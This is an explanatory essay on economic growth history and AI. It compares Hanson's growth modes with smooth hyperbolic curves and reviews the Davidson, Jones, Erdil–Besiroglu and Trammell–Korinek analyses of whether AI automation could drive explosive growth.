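Roodman's smooth curve predicted too little growth in the nineteenth century and too much in recent decades. Such errors would make sense if growth stays fairly steady for long periods and occasionally jumps. The economist Robin Hanson built a forecast on this idea in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), which divides the past two million years into eras of hunting, farming and industry.

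### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson calls the source of growth in each era a mode and gives it a constant doubling time. In the simplest version, world output is the sum of all the modes:

Y = A₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + …

Here A is a mode's size at the start and d is its doubling time. Farming starts tiny but doubles much faster than hunting, so it eventually accounts for most of the total. Overall growth then rises to farming's rate and stays there until a faster mode catches up.

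Hanson fitted this equation to De Long's GWP estimates, with newer population figures for the time before 10,000 BCE. A sum of four modes had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. The sum has an advantage in this comparison because it has eight adjustable numbers, while the hyperbolic curve has three. One of the four modes also doesn't match any recognisable era. Hanson thinks it appears only because a simple sum makes the switch from farming to industry too abrupt.

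His preferred version therefore has three modes and a formula that allows gradual transitions:

combined output = (X^p + Z^p)^(1/p)

X is the output of the old mode and Z the output of the new one. When p is 1, total output is the sum of the two. A larger p makes the switch between modes sharper, and a p near 0 makes it slower. Hanson estimates a p of 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and workers. He estimates 0.094 for the arrival of industry, perhaps because farming and industry helped each other, with better farming freeing workers for factories and factories improving farm technology.

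| Version | Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest mode | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | – |
| | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 270 times |
| | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times |
| | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times |
| Three, with p | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | – |
| | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 times |
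| | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times |

Hanson forecasts the next era by assuming that its speed-up will resemble earlier ones. Dividing the industrial era's doubling time of 6.3 years by 250 gives 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by 140 gives 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year.

To estimate when the next era will begin, Hanson looks at how much world output grew under each earlier growth mode. If the industrial era had ended after as much growth as hunting or farming brought, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. If he counts only the doublings of the dominant mode itself, the dates move to 2067 and 2075. Hanson concludes that if we take the model seriously, a dramatic change is likely within the next century.

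### A pattern with two examples

The estimates of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks look precise only because the two past speed-ups happen to be similar. If the speed-ups were random draws from a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the next era's doubling time would run from about an hour and a half to seven years. That range includes the possibility of no speed-up, since the industrial era's doubling time is 6.3 years.

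Hanson adds a third example from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared, and the hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast. Including it narrows the range to between three and a half days and seven weeks. But brain size is not economic output, as Hanson acknowledges, so most of the apparent precision comes from the least comparable example.

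The forecast also depends on the choice of equation. The sum of four modes fits history almost as well as the three-mode version, but splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller steps. Its estimates of the next doubling time range from about three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

Hanson's forecasts have varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he forecast that the economy would come to double every one month to four years, possibly within 50 years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicted doubling every month or faster within about a century, and acknowledged that the data on the early eras are poor. The hunting era's doubling time depends mainly on an estimate that 10,000 people were alive two million years ago. Growing from 10,000 people to De Long's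 estimate of 4 million by 10,000 BCE takes one doubling every 230,000 years, whereas starting from 100,000 would take one about every 375,000 years.

Hanson also tested how well both versions predicted twentieth-century growth using data up to 1900. The sum of four modes predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold, while the three-mode version predicted only 22-fold. Like the smooth curve, both versions overestimate recent growth. The sum implies growth of about 4.7% a year in 2020, and the three-mode version about 5.7%. World output grew by 3.1% a year between 1990 and 2023, or 3.8% with the allowance for new goods that Hanson's data include.

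### Roodman on where new eras come from

Roodman objects that Hanson's equation, taken literally, implies that every later economic revolution was already under way two million years ago, on a scale too small to notice. If an industrial sector that made up half the world economy in 1903 had always doubled every 15 years, it would have produced about one cent's worth of output a year around 1200. The equation describes when each growth mode became visible but doesn't explain what created it.

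To explain jumps between growth modes, Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. However, Roodman knew of no simple theory in which the current state of the economy produces such jumps.

Roodman also extends Hanson's extrapolation beyond the next era. If that era has a doubling time of days or weeks, the one after it could arrive within days and double output every few seconds. If this pattern continued indefinitely, it would end in a singularity. Replacing the smooth curve with separate eras therefore does not by itself remove the singularity, even with Hanson's fitted numbers unchanged. Hanson stops at one more era because he expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of it.

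Output in 1820 was higher than the smooth model predicted. In a reply to Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman accepts for this reason that growth may speed up in episodes. Roodman also thinks there is a significant chance that all such episodes are in the past.

### Garfinkel's case against the smooth curve

The researcher Ben Garfinkel examined whether the economic growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy before the twentieth century. The growth rate clearly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this increase continued an older trend. A single jump in the growth rate fits the evidence at least as well as a long-running rise.

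Garfinkel uses population data up to 1700 to estimate b, the strength of the link between size and growth, at between −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's estimate of about 1 and, narrowly, Roodman's 0.55, but it is compatible with both steady exponential growth and a weaker hyperbolic trend. Garfinkel gives the result little weight because the data are poor. For example, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

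Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends the smooth reading, agrees that these figures cannot show whether growth sped up before 1500. A 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 is enough to reverse the trend.

| Population in the year 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Annual growth, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (De Long) | 0.038% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

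Garfinkel also looked at archaeological studies that estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Several show a burst of growth in one region, which the studies usually link to the start of intensive farming. Roodman thought this was the best part of the essay. Christiano replies that the bursts come at different times in different places, and that two exponential curves joined together will fit many random histories. People may also leave more datable remains when they change how they live, even if their numbers stay the same. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that such data are useless for this question.

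Steady growth within each era is also unproven. Garfinkel favours a messier alternative to the smooth curve than Hanson does, in which growth before the Industrial Revolution may have varied irregularly below a rough upper limit.

The figures after 1500 are more reliable, and Christiano argues that they show continuous acceleration. Garfinkel replies that a single transition could take several centuries and spread unevenly between countries, which would look much like continuous acceleration in world totals. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also raised populations elsewhere after 1500, but this one-time gain is weak evidence about the underlying trend. In a separate analysis, Davidson found signs of acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, and he lists the disagreement with Garfinkel as unresolved.

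### What each reading predicts

A forecaster who accepts the smooth reading expects acceleration to resume unless something such as falling fertility blocks the feedback. One who sees separate eras expects growth to stay within its present range until something as important as farming or industry arrives. On this view, the size of the economy matters only if it helps bring about that change.

Even if history is a few separate growth eras, growth could still accelerate greatly. Davidson argues that anyone who rules out another jump has to explain why growth jumped before but won't again. Garfinkel says that someone fully convinced of separate eras could reasonably start by thinking it more likely than not that there will be at least one more, though not by any particular date.

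Estimates of when the next transition will come depend on whether time is measured in doublings of output or in years. In Hanson's data, world output doubled about 25 times between two million BCE and 2000, with two transitions between growth eras. If a transition is equally likely in every doubling, the chance of one during a century of 3% growth is a little over a quarter. If a transition is equally likely in every year since 10,000 BCE, the chance is under 2% per century. Christiano prefers to count doublings and Garfinkel's regressions use years, but two transitions are too few to show which is right.

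In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky says that reading history as separate eras would weaken his case for explosive growth this century only somewhat, because Hanson's forecast is also dramatic. That understates the difference for anyone who doubts Hanson's pattern. A forecaster can accept separate eras without believing that they arrive at predictable intervals or bring similar speed-ups. For that forecaster, history shows that another jump is possible, but its probability depends on what AI can do.

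### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Whether the Industrial Revolution is a good precedent for AI depends on what caused it. Garfinkel summarises the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so machines that saved labour by burning coal became profitable there first. Using and improving these machines led to more systematic research, which kept growth going. On this account, a jump in growth requires several conditions at once. High wages also give employers a reason to replace workers with AI, but they have encouraged automation for 150 years without lifting American growth above its trend.

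Other historians emphasise energy. Before coal, people got most of their energy from plants, as food, animal feed or firewood, so the supply of land limited production. Grantham (2008), in *Explaining the industrial transition*, describes history as three steady states separated by two transitions, the domestication of plants and animals and the invention of engines that turn heat into motion. AI would be comparable if it removed a similarly basic limit, such as the number of human workers. Christiano objects that growth rose before coal could have caused it. Garfinkel agrees that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, but thinks earlier growth made it possible for England to use coal on a large scale.

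Garfinkel also draws on the historian Joel Mokyr's emphasis on the growth of useful knowledge. China's growth between 200 and 1800 seems to have come largely from new crops, newly farmed land and larger markets, whereas industrial economies came to rely much more on science and invention. If organised research was the decisive change, AI systems that do research would add to a process that already exists. Increases in research have so far kept growth steady, so AI would have to increase research far more than past expansions did to start a new era.

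According to Times Higher Education's *Industry in the bedroom, productivity in the mills*, the economic historian Gregory Clark thinks the Industrial Revolution is misnamed because productivity accelerated in farming as much as in manufacturing. If so, no single invention explains it, and it is harder to justify comparing it with a single technology such as AI. A reply to Garfinkel's essay suggests, more pessimistically, that only a limited number of transformative inventions exist and that people have found most of them in the past 200 years. AI might then find the rest sooner, but growth would eventually fade.

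The revolution also began in one small part of the world. China had roughly 30 times Britain's population but made little technological progress in the same period. Garfinkel considers this a problem for a theory in which more people produce more ideas, although Roodman's model leaves a large role for chance. Because the revolution began so locally, world output would have been a poor early indicator of it. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

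A similar lag could hide the start of an AI era. Suppose an automated sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every two years, while everything else grows by 3% a year. Total growth is 3.4% at first and 4.8% after five years, but it reaches 10% after ten years and 24% after fifteen. This calculation adds the output of the two sectors, as in Hanson's sum of modes. If the automated sector depends on the rest of the economy as much as Hanson estimates industry depended on farming, the change will be much slower. With his estimated p of 0.094, growth takes about 430 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the farming and industrial rates, compared with 40 years if p were 1.

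## Why growth sped up, why it then held steady, and what AI would change

A smooth curve and a series of separate eras can both fit the record of past growth, but neither explains why AI would change growth. The usual explanation of growth starts with people discovering better ways to produce things. Growth can speed up if the extra output increases the number of people making discoveries, and can hold steady if it doesn't.

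### A model with two equations

A simplified version of a model in Trammell and Korinek's survey produces both outcomes. Output depends on technology and the workforce:

Y = A N^α

A is technology, or total factor productivity (TFP), and N is the number of workers together with the tools they use. The exponent α is below 1 because land and other natural resources are limited. If α is 0.8, doubling the workforce raises output by only 74%, since twice as many people farm the same land.

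Technology in turn depends on research:

growth rate of A = h N / A^β

Here h is a constant. A fixed share of the workforce looks for new ideas, so a workforce twice as large finds them twice as fast. But ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and β measures how quickly. The examples below use a β of 3, close to what Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy. With β at 3, each time A doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep A growing at the same percentage rate.

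These equations can produce accelerating or steady growth, depending on what makes N grow.

### When more output meant more people

As long as better farming led to more people instead of richer people, N was proportional to Y. Substituting this into the first equation gives

N ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.8, population is proportional to the fifth power of A. When technology doubles, the population grows 32-fold while ideas become eight times harder to find, so the growth rate quadruples.

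Suppose the world has 4 million people and their number is growing by 0.02% a year. The population takes about 9,400 years to grow 32-fold, to 128 million, and by then it is growing by 0.08% a year. The next 32-fold increase, to 4.1 billion, takes only 2,300 years and ends with growth of 0.32% a year. This is hyperbolic growth with a b of 0.4. If ideas did not get harder to find, b would be 1, as in Kremer's theory.

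Growth accelerates in this model whenever 1/(1−α) is greater than β. With a β of 3, α must be above two-thirds. Nobody knows whether a β estimated from twentieth-century research applies to ancient farming, so the model shows only that population growth could have caused the long acceleration, possibly along with other factors. Davidson notes that a similar model by Charles Jones better matches the sudden rise in living standards around the Industrial Revolution when it includes institutional changes, such as patents, that increased the rewards for inventors.

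### The demographic transition

The demographic transition, in which people got richer but had fewer children, broke the link from output to population in the richer countries around 1880. In Charles Jones's model, higher incomes at first speed up population growth because fewer people die young. As wages rise further, parents lose more earnings for the time they spend raising a child, so they have fewer children. The economists Oded Galor and David Weil instead link the fall in births to faster technological progress.

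After the transition, N grows at a rate n that doesn't depend on output. Under the second equation, the growth rate of A then settles at n / β, the long-run formula that Bloom and colleagues use. If the workforce grows by 3% a year and β is 3, technology grows by 1% a year. Growth tends to return to this rate after a disturbance. Suppose a great invention temporarily raises the growth of A to 2%. Ideas then become about 6% harder to find each year, while the number of researchers grows by only 3%, so progress slows until it is back at 1%. This may be why electricity and computers each brought a productivity boom without changing the long-run rate.

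But the steady rate depends on n, the population growth rate. Once the share of resources going into research stops rising, technology can grow only about a third as fast as the population.

Even without the demographic transition, the number of children a person can have would have limited growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use parameters from surveys of earlier research to calculate that output should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the population in the long run. They argue that this fits the historical maximum for sustained growth, which they put at around 3% a year.

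### When machines can do all the work

If machines could do everything workers do, people could again use extra output to enlarge the workforce. They would build machines, which takes much less time than raising children.

Growth would rise even without new ideas. Suppose a machine worker and its tools cost $100,000 to build and produce $75,000 of output a year. If the economy invests a fifth of its output, each machine's output funds $15,000 of new machines a year. If 5% of the machines wear out each year, the workforce grows by 10% a year. If we ignore the limits of land and resources for now (α = 1), output also grows by 10% a year.

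Investment in ordinary machines cannot sustain growth by itself, because the machines need people to run them. If machines could also do the work of running them, each additional machine would be as productive as the last. Economists call this kind of economy "AK" because output is proportional to capital, K. It can keep growing through investment alone, without new ideas or more people.

New ideas then make growth accelerate. In the next table, technology starts out growing by 1% a year, and machines also do the research. Better technology lets each machine produce more, so more machines can be built, and these find more ideas.

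| Years after machines take over | Output growth, no new ideas | Output growth, with new ideas | Machine workforce, with new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11% | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 14% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 10% | 21% | 10 |
| 27 | 10% | 30% | 36 |

Growth passes the 30% threshold after 27 years, even though ideas have become seven times harder to find by then. The timing depends heavily on the assumed price of a machine worker. If one cost $200,000 instead of $100,000, growth without new ideas would be only 2.5% a year.

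Limited land and resources weaken these results less than one might expect. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, which suggests an α of about 0.95. Without new ideas, the machine workforce's growth rate would then fall from 10% to about 7.5% by the time it was 36 times larger. If technology instead improved by a steady 1% a year, output growth would settle at 1% / (1 − 0.95), or 20% a year. In today's economy, where about a third of income goes to capital, the same formula gives annual output growth of 1.5% per person.

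### How Davidson joins the two records

Davidson uses this explanation to reconcile ten thousand years of accelerating growth with 150 years of steady American growth, and argues that AI could restore the earlier feedback, with machines taking the place of people.

His report compares three kinds of forecast. The "standard story" extrapolates from recent growth, and ranges from a marked slowdown to growth of about 4% a year. The "explosive growth story" extrapolates from the acceleration in growth over the past ten thousand years. Someone who doubts all the theories can use the "ignorance story", in which growth has risen greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands, so we shouldn't rule out another rise.

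Davidson puts about 75% probability on the semi-endogenous account, in which a growing population kept economic growth steady, so slower population growth will slow economic growth without AI.

Davidson looked for theories in which growth stays constant anyway, and found that most of them need some parameter to have exactly the right value. One exception is a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms spread research more thinly, which holds growth steady. But the model implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, and that output would become infinite if governments banned new firms. Davidson finds both implications implausible.

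Davidson thinks the demographic transition, in which people had fewer children, did more to end the acceleration than ideas becoming much harder to find. The two-equation model supports this view. Growth accelerates even with a β of 3 as long as population follows output, but once that link breaks, a β of only 0.5 is enough to make growth steady. This depends on the model being roughly right, and Davidson thinks it reasonable to remain unsure why the acceleration ended.

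Davidson gives the following rough probabilities for growth in world output per person before 2100. They add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than 20 years, but no explosive growth | 8% |
| Average of 1.5% to 5% a year | 25% |
| Average below 1.5% a year | 40% |

Davidson therefore considers slow growth the most likely outcome, and explosive growth slightly more likely than a continuation of recent growth. He does not consider the figures robust, and says that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth anywhere from 15% to 60%. In the main text of the report, he says only that it is more than 10%.

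Economists in a survey he cites were far more confident that growth would continue much as before. All of them thought there was a 90% chance that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But they were shown growth data only for the twentieth century and were not asked about AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do all the work.

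### Benjamin Jones's objections

The economist Benjamin Jones, who has written on AI and growth, reviewed the report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. He objects to the argument that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it could do so again. The ratio depends on which ancient growth rate is used. If growth started at 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same argument would make 300% growth seem possible too. The safer conclusion is that growth once rose by about three percentage points.

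Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive, but replies that an economist in 1600, when growth had risen by only about 0.3 points, could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth. This is a good argument against ruling out 30% growth merely because it has never happened, but it does little to show that 30% is likely. The case for that has to come from the feedback between output and the workforce.

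Benjamin Jones also points out that after 25 years of 30% annual growth, people would be roughly a thousand times richer. Americans today are only about a hundred times richer than people at the edge of starvation. He adds that much of the world's technology would have to change, and that people who owned the old equipment or had the old skills would try to stop it. Davidson suggests that some of the growth could come without new infrastructure. If everyone in the world consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average output per person would rise about a hundredfold, which over 18 years is growth of about 30% a year.

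Benjamin Jones replies that this is a different argument, about spreading existing wealth rather than advancing the frontier. Poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he sees no explanation of how AI would solve those problems. Davidson answers that skilled people who move to poor countries often earn high salaries there, so a lack of skills must be part of the problem, and AI could supply those skills.

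Their main disagreement is about weak links. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might worsen traffic. Faster travel would require new inventions, and research also has slow steps. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people to build one.

Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson gets a fourfold rise because he assumes that people can more easily replace one task with another. Spread over ten years, a 50% gain adds about 4 points a year to growth and a fourfold gain about 15, so neither would keep growth at 30% for a decade. But both calculations leave half of all tasks unautomated, whereas machines in the two-equation model can do every task.

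Benjamin Jones and Davidson were closer to agreement by the end of their exchange. Jones found a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, and Davidson agreed that growth that fast becomes less plausible the longer it lasts.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's case in 2023

Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed three reasons why AI that can do most human work might cause explosive growth and nine reasons why it might not.

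One reason to expect growth to accelerate is that new ideas raise output, which supports more AI workers, who produce more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.32 as the return to research, which corresponds to a β of about 3.1. Growth then accelerates if α is above 0.68, so it can accelerate even if land or other fixed inputs substantially limit production. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that growth in the simplest AK model dies out if α is even slightly below 1. Continuing technological progress answers part of this criticism because it removes the need for α to be exactly 1.

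The Foundation for American Innovation also expects the return to research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. If the return fell to 0.1, growth would accelerate only if α were above 0.9. The present income share of natural resources suggests an α of 0.95, which is only slightly above that threshold.

Another reason is that people could build AI workers quickly, even if technology stood still. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing equipment and electricity for an AI worker would cost about $15,000, assuming it needs as much computation as a human brain. In their model, 70 cents of every dollar invested goes to AI workers and 30 cents to ordinary capital. Each dollar then yields about $1.50 of output a year, so an economy that reinvests a fifth of its output would grow by 30% a year.

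This result is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. The next table applies their formula to other costs, still assuming that a fifth of output is invested and that the machines don't wear out.

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $115,000 (the same, plus a $100,000 robot) | 7% |
| $150,000 (ten times as much computation) | 6% |

The extra $100,000 is roughly what Erdil and Besiroglu say an industrial robot costs. They expect robots to get cheaper, and many jobs don't need one. They also expect computing costs to halve about every two and a half years, which in a little over eight years would offset a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain. If wear reduced the value of machines by 30% each year, the economy would have to reinvest 40% of its output to grow by 30%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but the United States has not.

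The remaining reason is a one-time jump in output. If AI quickly automated 90% of tasks, output could rise a hundredfold under one plausible assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the other two because nobody knows what share of tasks would remain unautomated, and because the jump might take too long to count as explosive.

They then rate how likely each objection is to prevent explosive growth. Five objections get a 10–33% chance: regulation, shortages of physical inputs, slow automation, AI systems that do not reliably do what people want, and official statistics that miss the growth. The other four, including the objection that people might insist on goods and services from other humans, get a 1–10% chance.

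Regulation could work because training advanced AI takes large amounts of computing equipment, which governments can monitor. But the gains from using AI would be enormous, and better software keeps reducing the equipment needed. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from leaving the country, but smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway. This is an imperfect precedent because England was trying to stop other countries from using its technology, whereas AI regulation could also restrict use at home.

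Physical inputs would limit how long explosive growth could last more than whether it could start. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and that built-up land could grow nearly a hundredfold. If output could grow only a hundredfold, 30% annual growth could last about 18 years. Minerals, factories and power grids might run short much sooner because their supply takes time to expand. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China has grown around 15% in a single year, so the world would need only to double China's best rate.

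They consider demand for human-made goods a weak objection. In their most pessimistic calculation, even if people insisted on human labour for a quarter of everything they buy, and nothing else could easily replace it, automating the rest would still raise output eightfold. But growth would average 30% a year only if that rise took less than eight years, so the objection could matter if automation were slow. Several mild obstacles could also combine to keep growth below that rate, even if none would do so alone.

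Suppose each of the stronger objections had a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth, and each of the others had a 5% chance. If all nine were independent, the chance that none of them prevented it would be about 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a higher figure because they think the objections would tend to fail together. Very capable AI, for example, would help people get around many obstacles at once. They conclude that if AI can do nearly all human work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, by which they mean a 33–66% chance.

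This was the debate in 2023, when the main question was whether standard growth models allow explosive growth at all. Researchers have since focused more on the transition. For example, in their 2026 scenarios, Korinek and colleagues also model how displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations.

### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek's survey, revised in 2025 and since published in the *Annual Review of Economics*, examines which kind of work machines would have to take over for growth to speed up. An earlier abstract said that AI in production "typically speeds up growth". In the revised version, Trammell and Korinek go further and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if humans still did all the research, but that automating research alone might not.

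In the two-equation model, if machines do the research but people still produce everything else, more output funds more machine researchers. Doubling technology, A, doubles output and therefore the number of machine researchers, but it also makes ideas eight times harder to find. The extra researchers offset only part of that difficulty, so long-run growth in technology rises only from a third of population growth to half of it.

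The next table ignores limits on natural resources and assumes that the human population grows by 1% a year. The machine workers are the same as in the earlier example.

| What machines can do | Growth of technology | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither production nor research | 0.33% | 1.3% |
| All research, but not production | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| All production, but not research | 0.33% | 10%, rising slowly |
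| Both | 1% at first, then rising | 11% at first, 30% after 27 years |

The second row shows only long-run growth. Before growth settles at that rate, automated research could bring a large temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months. In the model, if the share of resources in research rose a hundredfold, technology would eventually be ten times better than it would have been otherwise. The boom could include the invention of machines that automate production, which would make the acceleration last.

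Research automation could also have much larger effects if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly than economy-wide estimates suggest, as it seems to in computing. The effects are smaller in models where each invention makes an earlier one obsolete. In these models, faster innovation leaves inventors less time to profit from their work, so they invest less in it, and more research capacity might barely change the growth rate.

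The conclusion about production is more secure because it doesn't depend on how research works. But it holds only if machines can replace people throughout production, including in physical work, at a reasonable cost. This is a demanding condition, and an AI system that could do every office job but couldn't build or repair machines would not meet it.

### Evidence for the mechanism, but not for a date

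The historical evidence makes the feedback more believable. Growth sped up while rising output led to population growth, and it stopped speeding up after that link broke, as the model predicts. But the evidence is limited, because the early population figures are poor and the link has broken only once. The steady growth since then is weaker evidence against an AI-driven acceleration than it first appears, because investment could not produce more labour.

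Davidson builds his 30% probability of explosive growth by 2100 from separate estimates, only some of which historical evidence can inform. He gives a 45% chance that AI will be able to do any remote job by 2080, which he assumes is early enough for explosive growth by 2100. If such AI arrives, he sees an 80% chance that it would tend to cause explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it, or 60% for both. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and a small chance of explosive growth from some other cause brings the total close to 30%.

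Past growth is part of the evidence for the 80% but not for the 45%, which Davidson based mainly on a colleague's 2020 estimate of when enough computing power would be affordable. Expectations have changed since then. Trammell and Korinek cite a median forecast of 2033, from the prediction site Metaculus, for AI that can do any intellectual task at a human level. Someone who now puts the chance of such AI by 2080 at 90% and keeps Davidson's other numbers would put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 54%, even with no new evidence about past growth.

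Trammell and Korinek add that full automation may come eventually even without a sudden advance in AI. If machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will make them worth building. Suppose a machine costs $500,000 a year to run, and the worker it replaces earns $100,000. If wages grow by 2% a year, the machine becomes the cheaper option after 81 years. Halving its cost brings that date forward by 35 years, but the cost can't be worked out from past growth rates.

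## When automated research would make growth explode

Machines that could do every job would restore the old feedback between output and the workforce. But AI will probably take over some research tasks well before it can do everything, so a forecaster needs to know how much automation would make growth explode. Davidson and colleagues derive a threshold above which growth keeps accelerating, which they call explosive growth. If automation stays below that threshold, it raises the growth rate, but the rate eventually levels off.

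### How the feedback works

The size of the AI workforce depends on how much people spend on chips, how much computing each dollar buys, and how efficiently software uses that computing. Doubling any one of these doubles the number of AI workers.

AI workers can in turn improve all three. They can make software more efficient and design better chips. They can also do general research, which raises productivity in the rest of the economy, or produce ordinary goods and services. Both raise output, which pays for more chips and research.

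Diminishing returns counteract this feedback. The number b measures how strong they are in each kind of research, like β in the two-equation model. The main example here uses a b of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. To keep growth constant each time a technology doubles, research effort must double in software, rise by 15% in hardware and increase almost ninefold in general research.

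Growth is explosive if

fY + fS/bS + fH/bH + fA/((1−a)bA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one sector: production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or general research (A). Labour's share of income, 1−a, is two-thirds in the examples below.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the AI workforce grows by 1%. AI does a share fS of the research tasks in software, so research effort there rises by fS%, and software eventually becomes fS/bS% more efficient. Chips improve by fH/bH% in the same way. Output rises by fY% because AI helps to produce it, and by another fA/((1−a)bA)% because general technology improves. Dividing by 1−a accounts for the extra capital firms install. Better software, better chips and higher spending all enlarge the AI workforce, so it grows again by the sum of the four terms, in percent. If the sum is above 1, each round of growth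 is larger than the last.

| Tasks that AI does | Production | Software | Hardware | General research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4% in every sector | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 16.7% in software and hardware research | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% in hardware research | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100% in software research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100% in general research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

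About 13% automation everywhere is therefore enough, and so is 20% in hardware research alone. Automating all software research only just reaches the threshold, because the larger AI workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research. The threshold for hardware is low because chips have been easy to keep improving. When chips become twice as good, the AI workforce doubles. With 20% of hardware tasks automated, this raises research effort by 15%, which is just enough for the next doubling.

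### Just below the threshold

An economy can grow very fast without meeting the condition. If the human workforce grows by 1% a year, the same equations give the following long-run growth rates.

| Tasks that AI does in every sector | Sum | Long-run output growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.37 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 5.3% |
| 12% | 0.90 | 13% |
| 13% | 0.97 | 48% |
| 14% | 1.05 | no limit |

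At 13% automation, output eventually grows faster than 30% a year, even though growth is not explosive in Davidson and colleagues' sense. At 5%, growth looks much like the past. The economy could take a long time to reach these rates, so an observer might see little change for years after automation had passed the threshold. Nobody can measure f to within one percentage point, so the model can't reliably forecast growth near the threshold.

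### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors. The four terms add up to 1.32, and the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Of the 0.32 above the threshold, 0.25 comes from automating 5% of hardware research.

The six years start when software research is fully automated, so this is not a forecast for 2032. The result also depends on the initial pace of AI progress, which the simulation takes from recent trends. In a model of this kind, halving every initial growth rate doubles the time to the singularity. Unautomated tasks can hold back the automated ones, but Davidson and colleagues find that these bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads fast enough.

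### Estimates from chips and chess programs

The estimates of b come from fairly short histories. For chips, b is the number of times research effort doubled divided by the number of times the technology did. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is 4.2 doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times over the same period, so b is 0.19. Their narrowest and broadest definitions of research effort give 0.14 and 0.22.

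The model uses computing per dollar, which differs slightly from transistors per chip. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. With the same research effort, this gives a b of 0.17. The estimates from past data therefore agree quite well, but chip research could become much harder as engineers approach physical limits.

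The software estimate is less secure because it relies on the history of chess programs. Researchers can measure how much less computing a program needs to play equally well, and compare this with the effort spent improving it. If both the effort and the program's efficiency double, b is 1. But developers can test a change to a chess program in thousands of quick games, whereas testing a new way to train a large AI system can take a lot of expensive computing.

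The estimate of b for AI software depends on what counts as research effort. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that AI software becomes about three times as efficient each year. If research effort doubled each year, b would be 0.63. If it grew as fast as the computing used in the largest training runs, which has grown about fourfold a year, b would be 1.26. Full automation of software research would be more than enough for explosive growth in the first case but not quite enough in the second.

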